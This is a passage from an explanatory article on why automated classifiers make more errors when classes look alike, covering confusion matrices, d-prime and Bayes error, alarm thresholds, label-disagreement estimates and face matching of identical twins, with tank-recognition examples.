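# Why automated classifiers become less reliable when targets look alike

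## What reliability and difficulty mean for a classifier

An automated classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a radar image, to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans, and armed forces use them to recognise vehicles. Suppose a camera system has to tell pictures of tanks from pictures of buses on Monday, and pictures of T-62s from pictures of T-72s on Tuesday. The T-62 and T-72 are Soviet tanks that share a low hull, a rounded turret and a long gun. Even if the camera, software and weather stay the same, almost anyone would expect more wrong answers on Tuesday.

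Similar targets can even have the same written description. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) pairs each vehicle in MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles, with a short caption. Apart from the vehicle's name, the captions for the T-62 and the T-72 both read "a tracked medium main battle tank".

Why are classifiers less accurate when targets look alike, and can anyone tell beforehand which classifications to trust? The answers depend on what "reliability" and "difficulty" mean, and engineers, statisticians and psychologists use these words in conflicting ways.

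### Classes, features and errors

A classifier assigns each input to one of a set of categories, called classes. It does this using features, which are measured or learned properties of the input. An engineer designing features by hand might use the number of road wheels, since a T-62 has five on each side and a T-72 has six. A neural network learns its features from labelled examples, and its builders often cannot say what those features correspond to. For a classifier, two classes are similar when their feature values overlap. Wheel count separates the two tanks in a clear side view, but not when they are seen head-on or when tall grass hides the wheels.

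A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each class the program can output. Each cell counts how often the program gave that output for that true class, so the matrix shows which classes get confused, which a single accuracy figure cannot. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports an overall accuracy of 87.91%, but accuracy on a bulldozer was 99%, while 20.4% of T-72 images were misclassified as T-62s.

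With only two classes, one of which matters more, the cells have names. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave student pilots a simulated warning system for aircraft on course to pass too close. They fixed its errors in advance:

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| 46 conflicts | 36 hits | 10 misses |
| 34 harmless passes | 10 false alarms | 24 correct silences |

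The system was right 60 times out of 80, or 75%. Its hit rate was 36 out of 46 (78%) and its false-alarm rate was 10 out of 34 (29%). For a second experiment, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold, the amount of evidence that sets off the alarm. The system then produced 42 hits, 4 misses, 16 false alarms and 18 correct silences, so it was again right 60 times out of 80. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two systems, although the first missed 10 conflicts and the second missed 4.

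Automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data, adds a complication because it works in stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the classical design for radar images to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. A pre-screening stage discards background and keeps regions that may hold a target, a discrimination stage removes false alarms caused by natural clutter, and a classification stage assigns a category or even a specific model of target. Early papers used "detection" to mean only pre-screening, but later ones used it to include discrimination as well.

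The meaning of "classification" has also changed. In US Army usage, as Snyder and Qi (2004) note in *Automatic target recognition*, it originally meant telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones. A system that excelled at classification in that sense would separate Monday's tanks from the buses, and it could not get Tuesday's pictures wrong, because both tanks have tracks. Today detection usually means finding that something is there, classification means assigning it to a class, and identification means naming the exact model. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these tasks it describes.

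### Reliability belongs to a classifier and its cases together

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) follows an international standard in defining reliability as an item's capacity to do its job for a set period without failing, "under given conditions". For a classifier, the conditions are the most important part of this definition.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turn the idea into a formula. They define the probability of misclassification per random input, λ, as

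λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where x is a possible input, I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Op(x) is the operational profile, a probability density that describes how likely each input is to come next. Reliability is then 1 − λ, the probability that the classifier is right on the next case. Only I(x) comes from the machine. Op(x) comes from the world in which somebody uses it, and without it λ has no value. So "this classifier is 95% reliable" is an unfinished sentence, rather like "this car takes two hours".

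The definition also separates reliability from steadiness. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input, which is useless even though no small disturbance of the picture will change its answer. They also assume that successive inputs are independent. That assumption is somewhat doubtful in the field, where thirty video frames of one tank behind one hedge are closer to one case than to thirty.

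Besides the number, a usable reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and conditions for which the claim holds) and evidence gathered under those conditions, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026). Failure can be hard to define, for example when the program declines to answer and passes a doubtful picture to a human. Pan and colleagues count a justified refusal as reliable behaviour, but a plain accuracy score has no category for it.

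Some researchers use "reliability" differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, and measure reliability separately from accuracy. Their dimensions of reliability are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The separation makes sense for agents, because one that fails on the same known tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random at the same rate. But their measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs of a task. This equals 1 both when the agent always succeeds and when it always fails, so a classifier that labelled every T-72 a T-62 would get the maximum score. Anyone deciding whether to believe an answer has to consider first the probability that it is right.

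### A working machine can still be wrong

Engineers developed reliability theory for things that break. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) attributes failures in traditional systems to wear-out, material degradation or software bugs. A cracked lens or a crashed processor will also stop a target classifier, but most of its wrong answers occur while the camera works and the processor executes every instruction correctly. For example, the classifier may label a T-72 as a T-62.

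Carmakers faced the same problem and ended up with two sets of standards. The ISO 26262 series covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) covers vehicles that behave dangerously without such faults. Its first example of a cause is a function's inability to perceive the environment correctly, and it specifically mentions machine learning as an area where such causes matter. According to the standard, these shortfalls could be considered a kind of systematic fault, but it covers them separately because ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe.

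The usual remedies for breakdown do little for a classifier. It has no worn part to replace, and running it again on the same image will normally give the same wrong answer. Adding a second copy also does little. Two independent pumps that each fail one time in ten will both fail together one time in a hundred, but two copies of one classifier mislabel the same T-72. Pan and colleagues describe this problem among AI agents. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates doesn't give the chance that they all fail.

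Some errors are unavoidable even when the equipment is working properly. Automation that has to discriminate between two states of an uncertain world with imperfect sensors "will make occasional errors", as Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) put it in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. How often it errs depends on how hard the cases are, and "hard" has at least three meanings.

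### Difficult for whom?

Some cases are difficult for any classifier because the classes overlap. If some pictures of T-62s and some of T-72s yield the same feature values, no rule that uses only those features can separate them. *The Art of Misclassification* (2025) describes this as an intrinsic limitation of many classification problems that more data and computing cannot overcome. Statisticians measure the separation between two classes as d′ and call the lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error. This rate depends on the features used, so a camera sharp enough to resolve the road wheels can lower it by supplying a new feature.

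A case can also be difficult for a given machine, meaning that the machine tends to get it wrong, whatever the reason. It can be difficult for people too, which shows in their errors, their disagreements with one another, or the time and effort they need.

In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) checked whether these go together, using 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. About 50 people had labelled each photograph.

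Meng and colleagues measured difficulty in three ways. For the data, they counted how many of a picture's nearest neighbours, compared pixel by pixel, belong to another class. For the machine, a network with 89.93% accuracy, they counted how many layers of processing it took before the answer settled. For people, they used disagreement with the official label. The network mislabelled some pictures that scored as easy on all three measures. It labelled one aeroplane a ship when the plane was exactly side-on, with its wings hardly visible. Most of the similar aeroplanes in the training pictures appeared at an oblique angle, which might explain the error, but Meng and colleagues offer such explanations as hypotheses for further testing. Pixel neighbours are also only a rough measure of overlap between classes, since better features can separate classes that raw pixels mix up.

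Difficulty differs more between people and machines. In *LAION-C* (2025), vision models typically beat people on pictures that are partly covered or altered in brightness, while people beat most models, but not the best ones, on pictures broken into mosaics or distorted by digital glitches. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) attributes such gaps to the features that people and models rely on. If a distortion harms a model's performance more than people's, the model probably depends more on the features that the distortion destroys.

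*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) tests physical reasoning about videos. On the clips that were hardest for people, people scored 30.7% and the video model V-JEPA2 scored 50.4%. This gap does not show that the model reasons better about physics, because these clips were grouped together because most people got them wrong, and the model's score is close to what guessing would produce. The correlation between human and model difficulty over the whole set is more informative. It was 0.38, so human difficulty explains only about 14% of the variation in model difficulty. An operator who finds an image easy can therefore infer little about whether it will be easy for the model.

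### The danger of a circular explanation

Suppose the system mislabels a T-72 tank and the system's maker says the case was hard. If the maker's only evidence is that the system got it wrong, calling the case hard doesn't explain the error, and by that reasoning no failure could count against the system.

Published definitions come close to this circularity. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the probability that a given model fails on it, after a check has excluded defective questions. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) uses the share of models in a reference group that answer wrongly, and stresses that the result depends on the group. Both definitions are reasonable as descriptions, and examiners have long rated questions by the share of candidates who answer them correctly. The definitions become circular only when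 someone uses a model's failure rate to explain why that same model fails.

Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by measuring difficulty from something other than the errors they want to explain. Wickens and Colcombe used distance alone. A pass at three miles counted as a conflict and one at four miles as harmless, so they treated passes at those two distances as hard. For vehicles, researchers could use range, viewing angle or the measured overlap of features.

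Another option is to use one group of machines to predict which tasks another group will find hard. *DARE* (2026) split software-repair agents into two groups by performance level and found that the groups' difficulty rankings of 500 tasks correlated at 0.894. One group's ranking therefore predicts the other's well, but it does not explain why the tasks are hard, and *DARE* ties its difficulty levels to the agents tested. Image networks agreed less closely in *The Confusion is Real* (2026), where two networks shared two of their five most confused classes, otter and girl. The paper takes this overlap as a sign that some classes are intrinsically harder. That may be right, but ambiguous labels could produce the same pattern, and the paper finds such labels among the hard classes.

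An advantage of an independent measure is that it can be tested and found wrong. *SincDPNet* (2026), a study of sound recognition in bathrooms, computed a difficulty score for each class before training, from overlap, spread, class imbalance and other properties of the recordings. The score had almost no relation to the trained model's errors (a correlation of −0.07). The overlap between particular pairs of classes better explained particular confusions. For the T-62, it is therefore probably more useful to ask how much it overlaps with the T-72 than how hard it is to classify in general.

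### The same machine with a different mix of cases

Once difficulty has an independent measure, a simple sum shows how much an accuracy figure owes to the choice of cases. Take a classifier that is right on 99% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. If 10% of the cases are hard, its accuracy is

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.951, or 95.1%.

If half of them are hard, it is

0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.795, or 79.5%.

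The error rate more than quadruples, from 4.9% to 20.5%, although the classifier is unchanged. In Dong and colleagues' notation, I(x) is the same and only Op(x) has changed. Each additional ten percentage points of hard cases lowers accuracy by 3.9 points. Even in the favourable mix, hard cases produce about four fifths of the errors.

The mix can also reverse a comparison. Imagine a rival, B, that is right on 97% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones, and call the original classifier A:

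| Share of hard cases | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| 50% | 79.5% | 86.0% |

A buyer who tests on the easier mix picks A. B does better when hard cases make up more than about 12% of the total, so the result of a trial can depend on how the testers choose their cases. This calculation assumes that the rates within each group stay the same, but new weather or a new sensor may change them.

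The calculation also fails if "hard" means "the classifier got it wrong". Accuracy is then 100% on easy cases and 0% on hard ones by definition, and the calculation returns the error rate that went into it. If difficulty is measured independently of the classifier's errors, a user who expects a different mix of easy and hard cases can use the separate figures to recalculate overall accuracy. NIST asks developers to pair accuracy figures with test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, but leaves a breakdown by type of case optional. Without that breakdown, a user cannot work out the 79.5% from the 95.1%.

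## Feature overlap and the lowest possible error

The accuracies of 99% on easy cases and 60% on hard ones were only illustrations. The highest possible accuracy on two similar classes depends on how much their features overlap, and an exact formula gives it for the simplest kind of overlap.

### One feature, two classes

Suppose a drone camera looks down at vehicles of two equally common types, A and B, and software measures each vehicle's length. Type A averages 6 metres and type B averages 7. Blur, shadow and viewing angle scatter the measurements around each average in a bell-shaped curve, the normal distribution, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of half a metre for both types. The separation between the classes, d′, is the difference between their averages divided by this common spread:

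d′ = (7 − 6) / 0.5 = 2

Because d′ divides the difference between the averages by the spread, two classes can have nearly the same average and still be easy to separate if their measurements vary little. For example, a difference of one centimetre with a spread of one millimetre gives a d′ of 10.

The best rule is to choose the type that is more common among vehicles of the measured length. When the two types are equally common and their lengths are equally spread, the curves cross at the midpoint, 6.5 metres, so the rule is to answer "A" below that length and "B" above it. Moving the threshold to 6.4 metres would increase errors, because vehicles measuring between 6.4 and 6.5 metres would be classified as B although most of them are A. Moving it above 6.5 metres would also increase errors.

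The midpoint lies one standard deviation below B's average, so the classifier mislabels every B that measures more than one standard deviation short. Statisticians write the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point as Φ(z), where z is the point's distance from the average in standard deviations, negative if it is below the average. Φ(−1) is 0.159, so the classifier gets 15.9% of the Bs wrong, and by symmetry 15.9% of the As. In general the midpoint is half of d′ away from each average, which gives

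lowest possible error = Φ(−d′/2)

| d′ | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 15.9% |
| 3 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 2.3% |

This is the Bayes error for the two types. Halving the separation from 4 to 2 multiplies the errors by seven, so a modest increase in similarity can make a classifier much less reliable.

The formula assumes that both classes have the same spread. If two classes have the same average but one is three times as spread out as the other, d′ is zero, yet the best rule errs only 26% of the time. It assigns values near the average to the narrow class and the rest to the wide one. For real features, d′ is therefore a guide to the Bayes error, and the formula is exact only when its assumptions hold.

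### Moving the threshold

Often nobody knows the two curves, but d′ can also be worked out from a classifier's answers. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the standard formula for two normal distributions with equal spread:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z, the inverse of Φ, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For the cockpit warning system that Wickens and Colcombe tested, the formula gives a d′ of about 1.3 at the first threshold. At the lower threshold, the hit rate was 91% and the false-alarm rate was 47%, which gives a d′ of about 1.4, so lowering the threshold mainly traded misses for false alarms.

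The trade-off between missed targets and false alarms gets worse when targets are rare. If type B is hostile and makes up 5% of the vehicles, then 1,000 vehicles include 50 hostile ones and 950 harmless ones. With d′ at 4 and the threshold at the midpoint, the classifier catches 97.7% of the hostile vehicles, about 49, and raises false alarms on 2.3% of the harmless ones, about 22, so about 69% of its alarms are correct. With d′ at 2, it catches 42 and raises 151 false alarms, so only 22% of its alarms are correct. Most alarms at d′ = 2 are false because harmless vehicles outnumber hostile ones 19 to 1, even though the classifier is equally accurate on both types.

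The midpoint no longer gives the fewest errors here. At a point t standard deviations past the midpoint, towards B, the measurement is e^(d′t) times as likely to come from a given B as from a given A. To outweigh odds of 19 to 1, t has to reach ln(19)/d′, which is 1.47 when d′ is 2. In metres, the threshold moves from 6.5 to 7.24, which is longer than the average hostile vehicle. The effects of three thresholds, for 1,000 vehicles and a d′ of 2, are:

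| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 m | 3 | 293 | 296 | 14% |
| 6.5 m (midpoint) | 8 | 151 | 159 | 22% |
| 7.24 m (fewest errors) | 34 | 6 | 40 | 71% |

A classifier that never raised an alarm would make 50 errors, fewer than a threshold at the midpoint would. The threshold with the fewest errors gives 96% accuracy, but it misses two thirds of the hostile vehicles, and few commanders would accept that.

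The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing a hostile vehicle is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, that exactly offsets the rarity of hostile vehicles, and the midpoint is the best threshold. Designers of warning systems typically set thresholds low because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms, as Wickens and Colcombe note, and in some air traffic control systems well over half of the alarms may be false. Every threshold in the table produces errors, as would any threshold between them, because moving the threshold only changes which of the overlapping vehicles the classifier gets wrong.

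### More features, more noise, more classes

A classifier rarely has to rely on length alone. With several features, each class forms a cloud of points instead of a curve, and d′ becomes the Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance between the centres of the two clouds, measured in units of their spread along each direction and corrected for features that vary together. The error formula stays the same if both clouds are normally distributed and have the same shape.

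For independent features the calculation is easy, because the squares of the separate d′ values add up:

d′² = d′₁² + d′₂² + …

If length gives a d′ of 2 and an independent measurement of engine heat gives 1.5, together they give √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5, and the lowest possible error falls from 15.9% to 10.6%.

Many weak features can add up to a very strong one. Bartlett and McCarley asked volunteers to judge by eye whether blue or orange was dominant in images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel had a 52% chance of being blue in a blue-dominant image and a 48% chance in an orange-dominant one. A guess based on one pixel's colour is wrong 48% of the time, and the pixel's d′ is only 0.08. Because the 65,536 pixels are independent, their squared d′ values add, which gives the whole image a d′ of about 20. A program that counted all the pixels would almost never be wrong.

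Extra features help much less in photographs of vehicles because the features usually vary together. Two independent features that each have a d′ of 2 give a combined d′ of 2.83. If both separate the classes in the same direction and have a correlation of 0.9 within each class, the combined d′ is only 2.05, because the second feature mostly repeats the information in the first, including its errors.

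How a system combines its evidence also matters. According to Bartlett and McCarley, the best way for two independent observers, such as a person and a machine, to pool their estimates is to weight each one in proportion to that observer's d′. If the d′ values are 3 and 1, this gives a combined d′ of 3.16. Equal weighting gives 2.83, which is worse than using the stronger observer alone.

Noise makes the vehicles' measurements overlap more, even though the vehicles themselves differ as much as before. If haze doubles the spread of the measurements, d′ halves, and a lowest possible error of 2.3% rises to 15.9%. Averaging four measurements with independent noise would halve the spread and restore the original figure, but four frames taken moments apart through the same haze may share much of their noise.

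Adding classes creates more ways for a classifier to be wrong. Suppose several equally common vehicle types are evenly spaced in length, with a d′ of 3 between neighbours. The classifier misidentifies 6.7% of vehicles of the types at either end, which have one neighbour, and 13.4% of those of the types in between, which have two. The average error rate is 8.9% for three types and 12% for ten.

With several features, a class can have many more than two neighbours. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier's error rate on any one of them is at most the sum of the error rates it would have in telling that class from each of the others separately. Twenty classes at a d′ of 6 therefore add at most 2.7 percentage points in total, while a single lookalike at a d′ of 2 can add almost 16. The number of classes a system can name is a poor guide to the difficulty of its task unless one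 also knows how close the classes are.

### Does similarity make errors unavoidable?

The argument from similarity to unavoidable error does not depend on normal curves. It has three premises:

1. The classifier's answer depends only on the feature values it receives.
2. Some of those values occur in both classes.
3. Each object belongs to only one class.

Whatever the classifier answers for a shared value, it will therefore be wrong about some of the objects with that value. In the drone example with equally common types, about 69% of vehicles that measure 6.7 metres are type B, so always answering "B" is wrong for 31% of them and always answering "A" is wrong for 69%. Choosing randomly doesn't help either, since a classifier that answered "B" for 69% of these vehicles, to match their true frequency, would be wrong about 43% of the time.

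The Bayes error is the average of these smallest unavoidable shares over all the feature values that the classifier will meet. For two classes,

Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the probability that an object with the given feature values belongs to the first class.

The third premise is safe for tanks, but less so for categories such as emotions, since a remark can be both angry and sad. The second is an empirical claim, and similar appearance is weak evidence for it. A T-62 and a T-72 look alike to most people, but a clear side view shows that they have different numbers of wheels. Overlap can also be too small to matter. Normal curves never reach zero, so every pair of classes overlaps in the model, but at a d′ of 10 the best classifier would make only about three errors in ten million classifications.

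The first premise is true of any program, but it doesn't specify which features the program receives, and the conclusion depends on them. A second view from the side, like a sharper camera, can reveal wheels that were hidden in a head-on view. A second view from the same angle would help much less, because whatever hid the wheels in the first picture probably hides them in the second. The limit therefore depends on the measurement, and it is a mistake to say that two types of tank have a Bayes error of 16% without saying what the sensor measured and under what conditions.

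Software that sharpens or enlarges an image cannot reduce the lowest possible error. The processed image is computed from the same pixels, so an ideal classifier could get the same information from the original. Processing can raise the lowest possible error by discarding information, for example when a program shrinks an image before classifying it.

Context can also lower the error. Learning that only 5% of the vehicles in an area are hostile lowers the Bayes error in the example from 15.9% to 4.0%, because the classifier now calls nearly everything harmless. It is no better at telling a hostile vehicle from a harmless one of the same length. Context that varies from case to case is more useful. If a vehicle is travelling in a convoy that someone has already identified, its position is a new feature that can separate vehicles that look the same.

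Even a classifier that uses the exact probabilities cannot have an error rate below the Bayes error. In practice, classifiers are trained on a limited number of examples and usually make more errors.

### Estimating the limit from disagreement

Nobody can draw the curves for photographs, because an image has thousands of pixels and the probability that a given arrangement of them shows one class rather than another is unknown. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate this probability by asking people what each picture shows. If 40 out of 50 people say an animal and 10 say an artefact, they take p to be 0.8, and the picture contributes 0.2 to the average. The method uses only the votes and doesn't need a trained classifier or the pictures themselves.

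Researchers collected several labels for each picture in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and grouped its ten categories into two. They estimated the lowest possible error, or Bayes error, at 3.48%. An ordinary image network had an error rate of 3.85% on labels drawn from the same votes, so by this estimate it had little room to improve. The researchers also applied the method to papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with acceptance and rejection as the two classes and reviewers' scores in place of votes. The estimates ranged from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. These figures assume that the final decision on each paper is a random draw, with odds given by the reviewers' scores. Someone with other information, from reading the paper or knowing the area chair, might predict the decisions more accurately.

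In all four two-class tasks that Ishida and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the Vision Transformer network made fewer errors than the estimated minimum, which should be impossible. They first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test pictures, but its error was still below the minimum on a fresh test set. They found a better explanation: the people who voted on the labels had seen pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels came from searches for full-size pictures. The voters therefore disagreed more than they should have for pictures labelled that way, which made the estimated minimum too high. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from the votes, its error was about equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

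Too few votes, by contrast, make the estimate too low. If half of all people would choose each of two classes for a picture, that picture should contribute 0.5 to the estimate. With only three voters, all three agree a quarter of the time, and the picture contributes zero. The rest of the time they split two to one, and it contributes a third. The average contribution is 0.25, half the true value. With one voter, the contribution is always zero.

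*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this bias shrinks quickly when most pictures are clear and slowly when many are close to 50–50. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 votes per picture, the earlier theory allowed the estimate to be off by as much as 55.7 percentage points, which made the guarantee useless. The paper lowers that bound to 0.28 points, but this is still more than five times the Vision Transformer's error rate on the task, which was 0.05%.

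Ushio and colleagues also warn that calibration alone does not make a confidence score a safe replacement for the votes. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A program that answers "50%" for every picture in a collection with equal numbers of cats and ships is perfectly calibrated, but its scores would give a Bayes error of 50% for a task that is close to trivial. The researchers show that isotonic calibration, a recalibration method, gives the correct Bayes error with enough data, provided that the original scores rank the pictures correctly.

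The choice of estimator can matter more than any of this. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) studies GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled by people for emotion, and concludes that at least about a third of the error is irreducible. For the most accurate model in one of its comparisons, the irreducible share is 39% under one estimator and 100% under another. Someone deciding whether to pay for a better model would draw opposite conclusions from these two estimates.

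Disagreement between people also measures something slightly different from overlap between features. Fifty people who have never studied tanks might split evenly over a clear side view of a T-72, which would suggest an error of 50%, although anyone who knows about the wheels could identify it. They might also all agree on the wrong answer, and the picture would then count as perfectly clear. For military vehicles, the method probably needs many trained analysts per image, working from exactly the same input as the classifier. Even then, it estimates how much information those analysts can extract from the picture, and a machine might extract more.

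### Identical twins

Face recognition is a good real-world example because identical twins are about as similar as two classes of natural object can be. A face-matching program computes a similarity score for two photographs and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. It is in effect a two-class classifier, with "same person" and "different people" as its classes and the score as its only feature.

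NIST, the US standards institute, tested hundreds of these programs on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, set each program's threshold so that it wrongly matched only one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people of the same sex. They then counted how often it matched one twin to the other. Five of the programs that did best on ordinary police photographs gave these results:

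| Two different people | Wrongly matched |
|---|---|
| Unrelated, same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sex | 2.9–16.2% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78–85% |
| Identical twins | 99.5–99.6% |

At the same threshold, these programs failed to match two photographs of the same person only about 0.2% of the time. Their overall error rates look almost perfect because few of the comparisons are between twins. Different-sex fraternal twins look less alike on average than same-sex ones, and the programs confuse them less often.

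The scores for identical twins are very close to the scores for two pictures of one person. According to Hanaoka and colleagues, a threshold high enough to reject the twins would therefore also reject genuine matches, making the programs operationally useless. The few programs with low false-match rates for identical twins also failed to match pictures of the same person. Scores were somewhat lower for older twins, whose faces have had longer to diverge, but they stayed above the threshold.

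The better set of photographs came from a festival for twins, and both pictures in each pair were taken on the same day, whether they showed one person or two twins. That probably made genuine pairs look more alike than they would at a border, and so easier to tell apart from pairs of twins. About 90% of the twins in this set were identical, so the rates for fraternal twins are based on far fewer people. These weaknesses can change the figures for fraternal twins, but the rate for identical twins is above 99%, which leaves little doubt about the result.

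Since then, performance on ordinary faces has continued to improve. *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* (Biometric Update, November 2026) reports that the leading programs miss 0.20% of genuine matches between police photographs at a threshold ten times stricter, which allows one false match in 100,000. Twins remain an exception. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), still lists them among the caveats to accurate face search and names twins and siblings as a cause of high scores between different people. About 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin.

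NIST's threshold was chosen with strangers in mind, so the 99.5% figure doesn't prove that the faces themselves are indistinguishable. In *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve current face matchers on 80 sets of celebrity twins, using a threshold chosen on other twins. Half of the comparisons showed the same person and half showed two twins. Accuracy was between 73% and 77%, compared with about 97% on five standard test sets. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, d′ would have fallen from about 3.8 to 1.4.

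Accuracy also varied widely between sets of twins. The matcher that Zang and colleagues studied most closely was below 60% accurate for seven sets and at least 90% accurate for seventeen. In the easier examples they show, most pictures are nearly frontal with little covering the face, while the harder ones include caps, hair over the forehead and turned heads. This fits the account of noise above, since variation between pictures of one person widens the spread and lowers d′ even if the twins are no more alike.

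Some of the remaining errors are also avoidable. In 43 of the 80 sets, one twin has a mole, freckle or other skin mark that could identify them. Zang and colleagues took three of these sets, digitally erased the mark from one twin's pictures and ran the comparison again. The scores hardly changed. The marks were visible in the small pictures that the matcher received, but the features it extracted contained almost no trace of them. The likely reason is the matcher's training, though one change, leaving out mirror-image copies of faces, brought no significant improvement.

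Other results suggest that faces contain more information than these matchers extract. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* describes an earlier experiment in which 25 people judged 100 pairs of pictures with no time limit. They averaged 93% correct, with individual scores from 78% to 100%. They cited moles, scars or freckles for over 40% of the pairs they got right and 15% of those they got wrong. *Twin identification over viewpoint change* (2022) reports that a network trained to distinguish twins had error rates between 9.4% and 13.8% on high-quality frontal pictures.

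These figures come from different photographs, mostly larger and better controlled than the celebrity pictures, so they do not show that people beat machines at this task. *Twin identification over viewpoint change* itself found that a network outperformed people when the angle of the face varied. But the Bayes error cannot be higher than the error rate of any classifier on the same kind of input, so for good frontal portraits it is probably below 10%, far from the near-total failure in NIST's test.

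Sharper pictures could lower the minimum error further. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest using skin texture, such as the pattern of pores, and cite a patented method that needs at least 120 pixels between the eyes. The festival portraits had several hundred, but the median in the immigration pictures NIST used was 42. Many face-recognition networks also shrink their input images to save time.

Measuring a different feature avoids the problem. Identical twins have distinct fingerprints and irises, so Biometric Update's *FBI twin research highlights why multimodal biometrics still matter* recommends a second kind of check when a face cannot establish someone's identity. It describes a British traveller whom border officials in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, questioned because records appeared to link her to an earlier trip to Amsterdam that her identical twin had made.

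## Why trained classifiers do worse on similar classes

The face matchers that missed visible moles made errors they could have avoided with the same pictures. Such errors are part of a classifier's excess error, which is its error rate minus the Bayes error. If the best possible rule would be wrong 16% of the time and a trained program is wrong 24% of the time, the program's excess error is 8 percentage points. Better training can lower the excess error, but lowering the Bayes error requires better measurements. Both kinds of error tend to grow as classes become more similar, and a calculation for a very simple kind of training shows why.

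### Two averages learned from examples

In the drone example, the software was given the average length of each vehicle type. Real software has to estimate such averages from labelled examples. With one feature, this reduces accuracy very little, since the average of 50 measurements is typically off by 0.14 standard deviations. With 100 features, the estimate is off by about that much in each, and the small errors add up.

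Suppose there are p features and each class's cloud of points has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so that d′ is simply the distance between the two centres. A program receives n examples of each class, averages them, and assigns every new object to the class with the nearer average. The ideal rule would compare objects along the line between the true centres. The program uses the line between the estimated centres, and the squared length of that line is about

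d′² + 2p/n

The first term is the real difference between the classes. The second is noise, and each average contributes p/n to it. For 100 features and 50 examples per class, the noise term is 4, so the noise has a length of 2. When d′ is 4, the program's line is about 27 degrees off the true one. When d′ is 2, the real difference and the noise are equally long, and the line is 45 degrees off. When d′ is 1, the line is 63 degrees off because sampling noise affects its direction more than the real difference does.

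Along a tilted line the classes look closer together. Their separation shrinks by a factor of d′/√(d′² + 2p/n), and putting the reduced separation into the formula for the lowest possible error gives

error ≈ Φ(−d′² / (2√(d′² + 2p/n)))

| d′ | Lowest possible error | Error after training | Excess error (points) | Share of the possible gain over guessing that is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 1.4 | 3% |
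| 3 | 6.7% | 10.6% | 3.9 | 9% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 24.0% | 8.1 | 24% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 41.2% | 10.3 | 54% |

In this example, the excess peaks at a d′ of about 1.2, then shrinks as the classes become more alike. It would be zero if the classes were identical, because the ideal rule and the trained one would both be wrong half the time. The last column keeps rising, so a trained classifier achieves a shrinking share of the little that the features allow.

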